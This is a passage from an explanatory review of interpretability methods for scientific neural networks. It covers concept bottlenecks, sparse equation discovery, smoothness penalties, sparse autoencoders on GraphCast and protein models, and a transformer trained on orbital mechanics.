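| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

On the two artificial data sets, accuracy collapses because the concepts were never sufficient for prediction. On the other three, it is 1.6 to 3.9 points below the standard network's. The CIFAR-10 figure probably understates the loss of accuracy, since the penalty removed very little of the leakage there. But the researchers deliberately gave the bird model only 12 of 27 attribute groups and the animal model only 20 of 85 attributes, and fuller lists would probably reduce the loss.

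Leakage also interferes with corrections. The usual way to correct a concept is to set its component to a standard high or low value, which erases any other information the network had stored there. In some tests, correcting several concepts in an ordinary concept bottleneck model increased its errors.

### When a missing concept contradicts the known ones

Omitting a concept can also make the named ones vary together in unexpected ways. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both.

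The missing concept is depth. Both distances shrink as depth increases, which suggests that they should rise and fall together, but they move in opposite directions on the surface. Parisini and colleagues call this "concept frustration", after a similar conflict among magnetic atoms. It occurs when the product of the three pairwise similarities between two known concepts and an unnamed one is negative.

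They also derive the best possible accuracy from the known concepts when all quantities follow bell curves and the answer depends on a weighted sum. In the simplest case, a known concept c has variance 1 and the omitted one is u = ρc + e, where e is independent of c and also has variance 1. The answer is yes if c + u is positive. The best accuracy from c alone is then

½ + (1/π) arctan |1 + ρ|.

This gives 75% for ρ = 0, 81% for ρ = 0.5 and 65% for ρ = −0.5. Omitting u reduces accuracy most when u tends to oppose c, because c then often indicates the wrong answer. Frustration requires at least two known concepts, but it reduces accuracy mainly through the same kind of opposition. In 600 simulated data sets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate under frustration, while black-box models did about as well as when the correlations reinforced each other.

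To detect frustration, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions of the named concepts inside a network with directions that a sparse autoencoder finds there without labels. (A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal values with many features, only a few of which are active at once.) They weight each direction by its effect on a separate classifier's answer, using the average of

p(1 − p) g gᵀ,

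where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and g is the gradient of the classifier's output before its conversion to a probability.

If g points the same way everywhere, every similarity is 1 or −1 and the signs can never conflict. A perfect classifier for the 600 simulated data sets would have this property, because a weighted sum determines the answer, so the frustration score on those data must come from imperfections in the trained classifiers. A simulation of the flat and round Earth avoids this weakness because its task is to decide whether a point lies inside a ball. There the score was higher for the round Earth, as expected (p = 0.005).

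The researchers also tested headlines for sarcasm and distinguished gulls from terns in photographs. In each case, they chose a third concept whose correlations conflicted with those of two others, and adding it to the model lowered the score. The p-value was 0.049 over ten overlapping training sets, which is weak evidence. Since the researchers already knew the missing concept, these tests do not show that the method can identify an unfamiliar one.

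### Must readable models be less accurate?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, especially for data whose columns already have a meaning. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use.

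Part of her argument is that many different models often fit a data set almost equally well. These models form the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is at most L* + ε, where L* is the smallest achievable error and ε is small. When the set is large, it has a good chance of including a readable model.

Learned variables are an extreme case, because every change of coordinates gives another model with exactly the same error. If a two-way map to physical variables exists, one of those models uses physical variables. But having many equally accurate models doesn't help when the readable variables lack information needed for the prediction. No function of x alone can predict the direction of change at both (1, 0) and (1, 2), because x is the same at both points. Similarly, a model that uses only colour and size, without hiding other information in those variables, cannot reliably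 identify an object's shape.

Few studies directly compare readable and learned variables using the same number of each. In the epidemic study by Evangelou, Cui and colleagues, the model in two learned variables and the model in two physical ones both crossed the threshold too early, by similar amounts. For alanine dipeptide, the oxygen's height matched a single learned number. Concept bottleneck models and their minimal versions also have equal numbers of components, and comparing them shows that using only readable variables makes predictions worse when the list of concepts is incomplete.

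These cases probably understate the cost of using only readable variables, because each involved a system for which someone already had good candidates. Even so, researchers identified the oxygen's height only after using a network to find where to look. The cost is unknown for the lava lamp in the study by Chen and colleagues, because it has no established set of physical variables to compare with the learned ones.

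## Can training make compact variables readable?

Many sets of learned variables fit the data equally well, so a researcher can add a term to the loss that favours some of them. The term may favour short equations, smooth motion, statistical independence or agreement with a measured quantity. It cannot raise the best accuracy that a network of a given size could reach, but training rarely reaches that limit, so the extra term sometimes makes the trained network more accurate.

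### Short equations

The SINDy autoencoder of Champion and colleagues looks for variables whose equations have few terms. (SINDy stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics.) The researcher first writes down a library Θ of candidate terms, such as z₁, z₁z₂ or sin z₁. Training then adjusts the encoder e, the decoder d and a table of coefficients Ξ, so that ΘΞ predicts the rate of change of z = e(x). The loss is

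‖x − d(z)‖² + λ₁‖ẋ − J_d ΘΞ‖² + λ₂‖J_e ẋ − ΘΞ‖² + λ₃ Σ|Ξ|,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the data, and J_e and J_d are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. By the chain rule, J_e ẋ is the rate at which the learned variables really change, and the λ₂ term compares it with the equation. The λ₁ term makes the same comparison after converting the equation's prediction back into data. The last term adds up the sizes of all the coefficients, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero. Every 500 passes through the data, training also deletes all coefficients smaller than 0.1, permanently.

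This cutoff depends on the scale of the learned variables. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³, replacing x by w = 4x changes the size of the cubic coefficient from 1 to 1/16. Training would then delete the cubic term, which is necessary for the model.

The main test used the Lorenz equations, a chaotic three-variable model of convection:

dX/dt = −10X + 10Y,  dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ,  dZ/dt = −2.67Z + XY.

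Champion and colleagues disguised the three variables as 128 numbers by multiplying fixed patterns by the variables and their cubes. Their network returned

dz₁/dt = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂,

dz₂/dt = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃,

dz₃/dt = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂.

There are seven terms here too, but they are not the same seven. The supplement of Champion and colleagues gives an affine map that rescales z₂ and z₃ and shifts z₃. It produces the Lorenz form, except that both products have a coefficient of size 5.5. Multiplying all three variables by 5.5 removes that difference as well:

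dX/dt = −10.0X + 10.0Y,  dY/dt = 27.7X − 0.9Y − XZ,  dZ/dt = −2.7Z + XY.

The map has only four adjustable numbers, three scales and a shift. All four are used to match the two coefficients in the first equation, remove the constant −7.1 and set the coefficients of the product terms to −1 and 1. This leaves 10.0, 27.7, 0.9 and 2.7, which no choice of scale or shift can alter. They are close to the true values of 10, 28, 1 and 2.67, so the choice of map alone doesn't explain the agreement between the equations.

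Only two of ten training runs produced equations with seven terms. Two produced ten terms, one produced eleven and five produced fifteen or more. All ten models left less than 1% of the variance unexplained, and the ten-term models had the lowest overall errors. Champion and colleagues chose the best seven-term model because it was shorter. The equations' error in predicting rates of change rose from 0.02% to 12.6% outside the range of the training data.

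Favouring equations with fewer terms doesn't always recover the textbook ones. *Discovering Governing Equations from Partial Measurements with Deep Delay Autoencoders* (2022) used the history of X alone and found a Lorenz-like system with six terms, one fewer than the original. But four of the six are nonlinear, compared with two in the Lorenz equations. Someone solving or analysing the equations by hand might well prefer the longer version.

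Training can also find different short equations that fit the same data about equally well. Champion and colleagues applied the method, with two learned variables, to a rotating spiral wave recorded at 10,000 points. Nine of ten runs produced models with two terms, of which three described a linear oscillation and six a nonlinear one, with similar errors. All the data came from a single starting state, so any equation whose solution traces the same loop at the right speed would fit.

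The pendulum runs were easier to judge, because the five that found the correct equation also had the lowest errors. One of the others returned a linear oscillator with fairly low errors, but its simulated motion looked clearly different. The library helped a good deal because it contained sin z, which made the correct equation d²z/dt² = −sin z available if z was the angle in radians. For w = 2z the equation would be d²w/dt² = −2 sin(w/2), which the library could only approximate. By including sin z, the researchers had therefore also supplied the unit of the angle.

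Estimating rates of change from noisy recordings is difficult, and Champion and colleagues list their method's need for nearly noise-free data as a limitation. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) tested a modified version of the method on one Lorenz trajectory with noise at 5, 10 and 15% of the signal. After a change of variables, the recovered equations again agreed closely with the original ones.

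### Equations that have to survive a simulation

An equation can fit the rates of change well and still go wrong when a computer runs it for hundreds of steps. FLARE, the method that Zhu and colleagues tested on three disguised driven systems, therefore simulates its equation during training. Its loss adds up

- the error in reconstructing the data;
- the error in the data decoded from the simulation;
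- the distance between the simulated learned variables and the encoded ones;
- the mismatch between the equation and the encoded variables' rates of change;
- the size of the coefficients.

The distance term adjusts the equation but not the encoder's targets. Otherwise training could reduce the distance by moving the encoded values towards a bad simulation. FLARE also feeds outside influences, such as heating or ground motion, only into the equation and not into the encoder, so an engineer can see which terms they act on and try out new ones.

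After the disguised systems, where an affine map was enough to recognise the equations, Zhu and colleagues studied three simulated applications with no known short equation. The table gives the error over 500 steps as a percentage of the size of the response. "New inputs" are kinds of heating, joint command or ground motion absent from training.

| System | Inputs | FLARE | Best of nine other methods | SINDy autoencoder with inputs |
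|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated plate | familiar | 4.4 | 3.0 | 42.2 |
| Heated plate | new | 3.2 | 4.5 | 40.8 |
| Robot arm | familiar | 1.5 | 1.7 | diverged |
| Robot arm | new | 1.6 | 1.8 | diverged |
| Building in an earthquake | familiar | 9.2 | 11.5 | diverged |
| Building in an earthquake | new | 14.1 | 15.0 | diverged |

The short equation evidently does little harm to accuracy over long forecasts, and may even improve it. But over the first quarter of the plate forecasts with familiar inputs, FLARE's error was 11.3%, against 6.3% for the best competitor. The results also don't show that anyone can read the learned variables, since there were no known equations to compare with. A simulated video of a driven Van der Pol oscillator is more informative about readability. FLARE recovered the oscillator's equation from only a moving grey pattern and the driving force.

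### Smooth motion

Physical variables usually change gradually, while the double pendulum's learned variables in the original video study often jumped. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning workshop, turn this into a training rule. They want variables that represent the system accurately, follow simple equations and are smooth in time almost everywhere. Their network, TIDE, combines a variational autoencoder with a small three-layer network that predicts the next state. "Simple equations" here means a small network, and nobody gets to see a formula for the dynamics. The smoothness penalty for each learned variable is

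Σₙ 5ⁿ |Δⁿz|,  n = 1, 2, 3, 4,

averaged over the data. Δ¹z is the change between two frames, Δ²z is the change in that change, and so on. TIDE first rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1, because shrinking it would otherwise reduce the penalty.

The higher differences penalize jumps heavily. A single jump from 0 to 1 adds 5 + 50 + 500 + 5,000 = 5,555 to the penalty, while a variable that swings smoothly between 0 and 1 at the pendulum's natural frequency adds about 0.25 per frame. The penalty also works against the most familiar variable, the angle, because its value jumps when the arm goes over the top. TIDE instead arranged the pendulum's states in a continuous ring, as DySIB did.

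Smoother variables also gave better estimates of the intrinsic dimension. Zhang and colleagues reran the earlier method with a bottleneck of 64 numbers for comparison:

| System | Correct dimension | TIDE | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Double pendulum with a spring | 6 | 6.00 | 4.46 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.26 | 3.86 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 3.60 | 4.29 |
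| Lava lamp | unknown | 4.99 | 5.05 |
| Fire | unknown | 8.01 | 10.39 |

The estimates for the last three systems are less reliable. The original study estimated 8, 8 and 24 variables for them, so the count for the fire has varied by a factor of three depending on the network and the estimator.

To measure readability, Zhang and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the learned variables and the physical ones. The estimate rose from 0.48 with the earlier method to 0.68 with TIDE for the single pendulum, but only from 1.35 to 1.39 for the double pendulum and from 2.05 to 2.08 for the version with a spring. The last two gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Smoothness may account for part of the single pendulum's gain. A change of coordinates leaves the exact mutual information between two complete sets of variables unchanged, but the estimate blurs each data point,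 so it tends to be higher when the relation is smooth.

They also used symbolic regression to write each learned variable as a formula in the angles and velocities. The mean squared error of these formulas was 0.006 for the single pendulum, compared with 0.34 for the earlier method, whose jumps no smooth formula could follow. One of the two pendulum variables came out as

0.26(0.0085ω − 0.52 sin θ − cos θ − 0.58)² − sin θ.

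The formula is explicit, but few physicists would recognise a quantity in it. The double pendulum's formulas have a more serious problem. The four learned variables should determine two angles and two velocities, but the velocities appear only as the difference ω₂ − ω₁, apart from one term that never exceeds 0.00021 and any terms with coefficients too small for the paper to print. Even exact learned values would therefore not be enough to work out both velocities from these formulas. The missing information may be in the small errors of the fit, or the variables may have lost it.

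Zhang and colleagues show the loss of accuracy in pictures. Accuracy fell most for the double pendulum, whose redrawn arms are somewhat distorted, and for the fire, whose flames are blurred.

Huang and colleagues penalise any distance beyond a threshold L₀ between successive states, and any distance beyond 2L₀ between states two frames apart. A second penalty spreads the states evenly over a square or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so that they can't all collapse to one point. They repeatedly turn both penalties off and gradually back on during training, which helps it escape poor solutions. Spreading the states evenly also changes what a learned variable means, since equal steps in it then correspond to equal shares of the data rather than to equal angles or speeds.

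A separate network then learns how the smooth variables change, and researchers can analyse it with ordinary calculus. They look for states where the rate of change is zero, compute the Jacobian there and read the natural frequencies from its eigenvalues. This works without a translation into physical variables, because a change of coordinates does not affect those eigenvalues. The averages over three training runs, in radians per second, were:

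| Motion | Expected frequency | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a spring | 8.94 | 10.63 ± 1.27 |
| Single pendulum | 5.43 | 5.16 ± 0.29 |
| Double pendulum, slow oscillation | 6.40 | 6.88 ± 0.87 |
| Double pendulum, fast oscillation | 14.01 | 16.15 ± 2.30 |

The weight on a spring is the simplest of these systems but has the largest relative error, 19%, so the errors probably come from training more than from the physics. Long forecasts were about as accurate as with the unsmoothed variables. One-step predictions improved for the mechanical systems and became slightly worse for a fluid flowing past a cylinder.

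A smoothness penalty removes jumps, but it cannot separate variables that are mixed smoothly. For the weight on a spring, y + x³, which mixes velocity y with position x, changes as smoothly as y alone. The penalty is also wrong for systems whose state does jump, such as colliding balls. Huang and colleagues leave such systems for future work.

### Independent variables

In fluid mechanics, several groups have tried to separate mixed variables with a β-variational autoencoder, hoping that independent variables will correspond to separate physical processes. The autoencoder minimises half the squared reconstruction error plus SciNet's independence penalty, with a larger weight β. Mo, Traverso and Magri (2024) note in *Decoder decomposition for the analysis of the latent space of nonlinear autoencoders* that such networks reconstruct flows less accurately than ordinary autoencoders, and that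 several variables may still influence the same part of the flow.

A linear example shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose the data consist of fixed patterns whose strengths follow independent normal distributions. Minimising the loss leaves an error of β in every pattern whose variance is greater than β and drops the rest. With variances of 10, 1 and 0.1 and β = 0.5, the network keeps two patterns, with an error of 0.5 in each, and drops the third, which adds 0.1, for a total error of 1.1. An ordinary autoencoder with two variables would have an error of 0.1.

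The example also shows why the penalty may not separate anything. If two patterns have the same variance, rotating their variables into each other leaves the loss unchanged. Such pairs are common in flows. In the wake behind a cylinder, where eddies break away alternately from the two sides, Mo and colleagues find that the main patterns come in pairs with similar energy, a quarter of a cycle apart. Their strengths follow the cosine and sine of a single phase, so they depend on each other as strongly as a spring's position and velocity do, and requiring them to be independent would not match the flow.

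Murata and co-workers separated the variables in the decoder instead. Their network gives each learned variable its own decoder and adds up the outputs, so each variable's contribution can be viewed separately. But a sum cannot represent effects that depend on two variables together. Mo and colleagues report that an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of variables is more accurate.

### Adding a measured quantity

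If a quantity matters to an engineer, the simplest course is to measure it and include it in the loss. An observable-augmented autoencoder does this with a small extra network ℓ that estimates the quantity from the learned variables:

‖x − d(z)‖² + γ(L − ℓ(z))².

Kai Fukami and Kunihiko Taira introduced the approach in 2023 for simulated gusts hitting a wing. They used lift as L and three learned variables. The approach is useful when the quantity has little effect on the raw data. An encoder trained only to reconstruct the data might leave such a quantity out, as it does a pendulum's velocity, but the second term forces the encoder to keep it.

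The extra term affects what information the variables contain, but it does not determine their form. The loss stays the same under any change of coordinates that both d and ℓ undo. The lift can therefore be spread over all three variables, and making one of them the lift requires replacing ℓ(z) with z₁. Even then, the term would not give the other two variables a meaning.

### Defining a variable by its effect

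Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, give every learned variable a meaning through a formula for what it does to the data. Their method, Edwin, works with distributions that change over time, such as the share of particles at each position. It approximates the share at position or size i and time t by

q(i, t) = exp(−Σₖ Zₖ(t) Yₖ(i)) / Ω(t),

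where Ω makes the shares add up to 1. This is the distribution with the greatest entropy, and so the fewest extra assumptions, for given averages of the functions Yₖ. The loss measures how far q is from the data, and adds the errors of two sparse equations, one for how each Z changes over time and one for how each Y depends on a known feature such as position. There is no encoder network. Training adjusts the values of Z and Y directly.

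For particles spreading by diffusion, Edwin found a single Z. Y was nearly proportional to the squared distance from the starting point, and dZ/dt was proportional to −Z². Since the distribution has the form exp(−Zr²), where r is the distance, Z is one over twice the variance v in each direction, so a larger Z means a narrower distribution. If v grows at a constant rate c, then dZ/dt = −c/(2v²) = −2cZ², which is the form Edwin found.

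Z is still not fully determined, because doubling Z and halving Y leaves q unchanged. With several variables, any invertible linear mixture of the Zs gives the same q if the Ys change to compensate. Only the preference for short formulas favours functions like x and x² over mixtures of them.

Edwin reconstructed the data about as accurately as autoencoders with the same number of variables. Its results agreed closely across ten runs from random starting values, whereas the SINDy autoencoder gave qualitatively different equations from run to run. The comparison favours Edwin somewhat, because several test systems have exactly the kind of distribution it assumes, and Chung and colleagues did not tune the competing networks. When conditions changed, Edwin needed part of the new trajectory to forecast the rest well. Once it had that data, its errors were usually no more than a tenth of the other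 methods' errors.

One test used real microscope recordings of RNA and fat droplets clumping together. The data gave the shares of 12 cluster sizes k over 28 minutes. Edwin selected one variable, Y = log k, from a library of powers and logarithms. The share of clusters of size k is therefore proportional to k^(−Z), a power law whose exponent changes over time. Z fell from about 2.75 towards 1.41, so clusters of two went from 15% to 38% as common as single particles. Physicists already use such exponents to tell what limits cluster growth. Chung and colleagues suggest that growth was limited at first by how quickly particles met, and later by how readily they stuck together. Diluting the mixture slowed the change in Z but hardly affected its final value.

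### Interpreting a network after training

Adding a term to the loss requires training the network again. Decoder decomposition, the method of Mo and colleagues, works on a finished autoencoder and so has no effect on its accuracy. It starts with the principal components of the flow, which engineers often know how to interpret, and uses the decoder's derivatives to find out which learned variables drive them. If pⱼ is one of these patterns, its strength in the decoded flow is aⱼ = pⱼ · d(z), and the chain rule gives

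daⱼ/dt = Σᵢ (pⱼ · ∂d/∂zᵢ) dzᵢ/dt.

Each term of the sum is the contribution of one learned variable. The contributions change over time, so a fair ranking has to cover many states. For example, if a single learned phase φ produces the strengths cos φ and sin φ, it has no effect on the cosine pattern at φ = 0 and its greatest effect a quarter of a cycle later.

In a simulated cylinder wake, Mo and colleagues found that the number of learned variables strongly affects how interpretable they are, and they could tell physical variables from spurious ones. They then used half an hour of wind-tunnel measurements from 64 pressure sensors on the back of a blunt body. By ranking the variables learned from these measurements, they could keep those linked to a chosen flow structure and filter out others.

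The interpretation can only be as clear as the patterns. In the wind-tunnel data, the two strongest patterns contain both the regular shedding of eddies and a very slow rotation of the whole wake, so a learned variable that drives them could represent either motion or both.

### Finding a variable that nobody has named

The methods differ in how much a researcher has to know beforehand, and in how much freedom they leave in the choice of variables.

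| Method | What the researcher supplies | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy autoencoder, FLARE | a library of possible terms | any re-labelling with equally short equations |
| TIDE, smooth state variables | frames close enough together for gradual change | smooth mixtures |
| β-variational autoencoder | the assumption that causes vary independently | rotations of equally strong patterns |
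| Observable-augmented autoencoder | measurements of a chosen quantity | any change of coordinates |
| Edwin | known features and two libraries | scale, and mixtures with equally short formulas |
| Decoder decomposition | patterns that someone can interpret | everything that training left open |

The smoothness methods need the least knowledge and can return variables for systems that no one has a theory for, but they don't name those variables. TIDE's formulas depend on angles and velocities that people had already defined, so Zhang and colleagues could compute them for the pendulums but not for the lava lamp. By contrast, an observable-augmented autoencoder makes only one quantity readable, and someone must already have measured it.

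Edwin comes closest to doing both. It found the power law in the RNA clusters without being given it, and its formula provides a way to measure Z in a new experiment, by plotting the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of the size and taking the negative of the slope. But the library already included log k, and the microscope data were already sorted by cluster size. Before Edwin could be applied to a video of a lava lamp, someone would have to decide what to count.

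## Do large predictive networks contain physical variables?

Most of the networks discussed so far had to describe a system with a few numbers. Large forecasting networks have no such bottleneck. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and keeps 512 numbers at each, about 21 million in all, through 16 layers of processing. These are too many to interpret one by one, so researchers look for known quantities within a layer and test whether the forecast depends on them.

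### Why a quantity is spread over many units

Each number in a layer is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Giving each quantity its own unit often has little benefit, because the next layer starts by computing weighted sums of these activations, which can recover a quantity even when each unit mixes several.

A network can also store more quantities than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units must record cyclones, sea ice and hot deserts, which never occur in the same place. The network can give them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read the amount of sea ice, a later layer multiplies the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. Sea ice of strength 1 gives 1, while a cyclone or a desert of the same strength gives −0.5, which the layer can set to zero. If a cyclone and sea ice did coincide,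 both at strength 1, the activations would be (0.5, 0.87) and each would read as 0.5, so the scheme works only when few of the stored quantities are present at once.

The first unit in this example responds to all three, so we can learn little from its value alone. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that single neurons in protein models also encode several biological concepts.

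### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe shows that a quantity can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. If a layer held two copies of the wind speed and later layers used only one, a probe could read the speed equally well from either copy.

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what to find. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained one on the eighth layer of GraphCast. It approximates the 512 activations v at each mesh point by

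v ≈ b + Σⱼ αⱼ wⱼ,

where b is a constant offset, each wⱼ is a fixed direction called a feature, and αⱼ is the feature's strength at that point. There are 4,096 features, but at most 32 can be active at any one point. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions until the sum reproduces v as closely as possible. The result has more numbers than the original layer, most of them zero. A direction found this way may correspond to one recognisable thing, as in the example with three, but a person still has to work out what it is by comparing the feature's activity with weather maps.

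To test whether the network uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it partway through a forecast and let the remaining layers run. MacMillan and Ouellette replace v with v + γαⱼwⱼ, so γ = 0.5 strengthens feature j by half and leaves everything else in v unchanged, including whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to reproduce. *PhysSAE* (2026) also requires changing the original network's activations. Deleting a feature from the autoencoder's reconstruction only shows whether the feature matters to that reconstruction.

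Probes and interventions can locate physical information in different parts of a model. In the video-generating networks studied in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), physical information was easiest to read in the middle layers, but interventions at many stages, including early ones, affected the physical plausibility of the video.

### Cyclones in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette scored each feature by how well it marked tropical cyclones. They used F1, which combines the share of marked points that lie in a cyclone with the share of cyclone points that the feature marks. A perfect score is 1. The best feature scored 0.48 and the best single neuron 0.01, so much of the information about cyclones lies along one direction but not in any single neuron.

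Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data. GraphCast may have inferred the ice from the weather, but any polar signal that follows the seasons would also follow the ice, and MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they have only a correlation. A sparse autoencoder trained on a GraphCast with random weights also produced features with daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data have those cycles.

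The evidence for the cyclone feature is stronger because they intervened on it. They changed its strength by up to 50% in either direction at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Strengthening it deepened the storm and weakening it did the opposite. At +50% the storm ran out of control, but with smaller changes it kept roughly to its path and died out over land. Its winds and pressures also stayed consistent with each other. Around a cyclone they should approximately satisfy

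g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv,

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the circling wind and f a constant for the Earth's rotation at that latitude. For moderate changes the two sides still agreed. Merely adding wind to the map would have upset this balance, though MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether later layers repaired an inconsistent change.

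*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) uses the same sparse autoencoder to study seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. Gu and Last picked one feature associated with convection (rising air) and one with vorticity (rotation) near the surface. Returning the convection feature to its usual storm-free level reduced the predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same to the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. The reduction was less than 0.1 hPa for features that were active equally often but unconnected with the storm, so the effect depends on which feature is changed.

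GraphCast tends to predict such storms too weak, so strengthening these features might correct its forecasts. Doing so cut the pressure error by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity, but these figures use the best feature strength for each storm, chosen in hindsight. When Gu and Last chose the feature strength for each storm using the other six, the median error was 7.4 hPa for convection and 2.5 hPa for vorticity, compared with 6.4 hPa for the unmodified forecast. Simply adding the average error of the other storms to the forecast gave 2.3 hPa.

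Another of their findings fits less well with the idea that a good forecaster must contain physical variables. One feature is active at the same mesh points whatever the weather, even when the researchers rotate all the weather to another longitude. Removing it raised the error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature of similar coverage that was tied to land made almost no difference. Many other mesh features matter less, but this one shows that a network can depend on a variable with no counterpart in the atmosphere. The feature may help carry information between distant regions, although a preliminary test by Gu and Last found almost no evidence of this.

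A physical property can also be spread over several features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored thousands of features on how well they matched the position, pressure pattern and intensity of 205 cyclones. They converted the scores for each property into shares pᵢ and computed 1/Σpᵢ², which is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and n if n features share it equally. This was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The intensity figure is probably inflated, because a feature with the same moderate activation in every storm would receive part of the score.

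In GraphCast's deeper layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's present position matched its position six hours later even better. This makes sense because GraphCast predicts six hours ahead, but it means "cyclone position" would be the wrong label for the feature. A network could similarly learn a pendulum's future angle instead of its present one.

### Directions that carry over to other systems

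In *Physics Steering* (2025), Fear, McCabe and colleagues studied Walrus, a network trained on simulations of many physical systems. They subtracted its average activations over smooth flows from its average activations over flows with vortices, and used the difference as a "vortex direction". Subtracting this direction during a simulation smoothed out the vortices. That result alone proves little, because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, and an intervention that stopped all change would also leave a smooth flow smooth. Adding the direction to a smooth flow produced vortices, which is better evidence. Directions for diffusion and for the speed of the simulation worked similarly.

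The vortex direction also affected systems that weren't used to find it. In a simulated gas, it produced more rotating structures, especially along shock fronts, where one would expect them. In a chemical reaction, where nothing flows, it turned moving spots into spirals. The direction therefore can't represent vorticity in the textbook sense, which is a property of a velocity field. "Spiral pattern" may be a better description. Fear and colleagues are also unsure how physically realistic the steered simulations are. When a simulation started far from the conditions in which vortices form, inducing them required steering so strong that it badly distorted the pressure and velocity fields.

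Some networks lack such compact directions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that networks trained on video store motion in a distributed, high-dimensional form, and suggests that the form depends on the training data and the objective.

### How many features have a known meaning?

Protein models are a good test case because biologists have catalogued the functions and binding sites of many proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 annotated all 16,384 features of one such model, ESMC, assigning 3,096 to structural motifs and 2,984 to binding sites for other molecules. Labelling every feature reveals little about the network, because a language model can write a description of any feature. Comparing the features with a catalogue is a stricter test, because some may match no entry. Those features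 might be noise, or biology that nobody has catalogued.

Interventions avoid the problem of labels. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general chat model to predict protein structures from its own activations and then to answer questions about what the proteins do. Interventions showed that its answers about function depend on the activations it builds up while predicting the structure. A matched model without the structure training scored lower on predicting function, at 0.638 against 0.683, where 1 is perfect.

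Steering also works in protein models, within limits. *ProtSAE* (2025) intervened on features for seven biological concepts, such as the response to bacteria, but warns that intervening too strongly can disrupt the model's representation of the protein.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Planetary motion is a cleaner test than weather or proteins because its state variables are known exactly from Newton's laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

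The researchers then tested how the network generalised from a few examples. They created 100 small data sets whose answers were weighted sums of the quantities in the Newtonian state, which are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained the network further on each data set separately (fine-tuning) and examined its answers for other orbits. A network organised around the Newtonian state should treat orbits with similar states alike and distinguish orbits with different states. A comparison model that received the true state did both, but the transformer often did neither.

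The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Symbolic regression on the predictions for five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three omitted the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the comparison model, so the symbolic regression did not cause the failure.

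Vafa and colleagues preferred this test to a probe because many quantities may be readable from a network, and a probe doesn't show which of them the network uses. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what a network may learn instead. A model fine-tuned to draw the board often drew boards with the wrong pieces but the right legal next moves. Its original training had rewarded predicting legal moves.

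Two studies from 2026 show how much the outcome depends on the training and the test. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to dividing positions into bins. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated internal codes, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a weighted sum of a bin's code gave its position with an R² of only 0.86. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the shortfall 1 − R² grew as V^1.33 and shrank as D^(−1.15), where V is the number of bins and D the amount of data. Ten times as many bins would therefore need about 14 times as much data to reach the same R².

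Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which kept small errors from building up. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done, and it predicts more accurately. Making the force readable therefore reduced accuracy somewhat.

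There may be a simple reason why the force appears when only two positions are available. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

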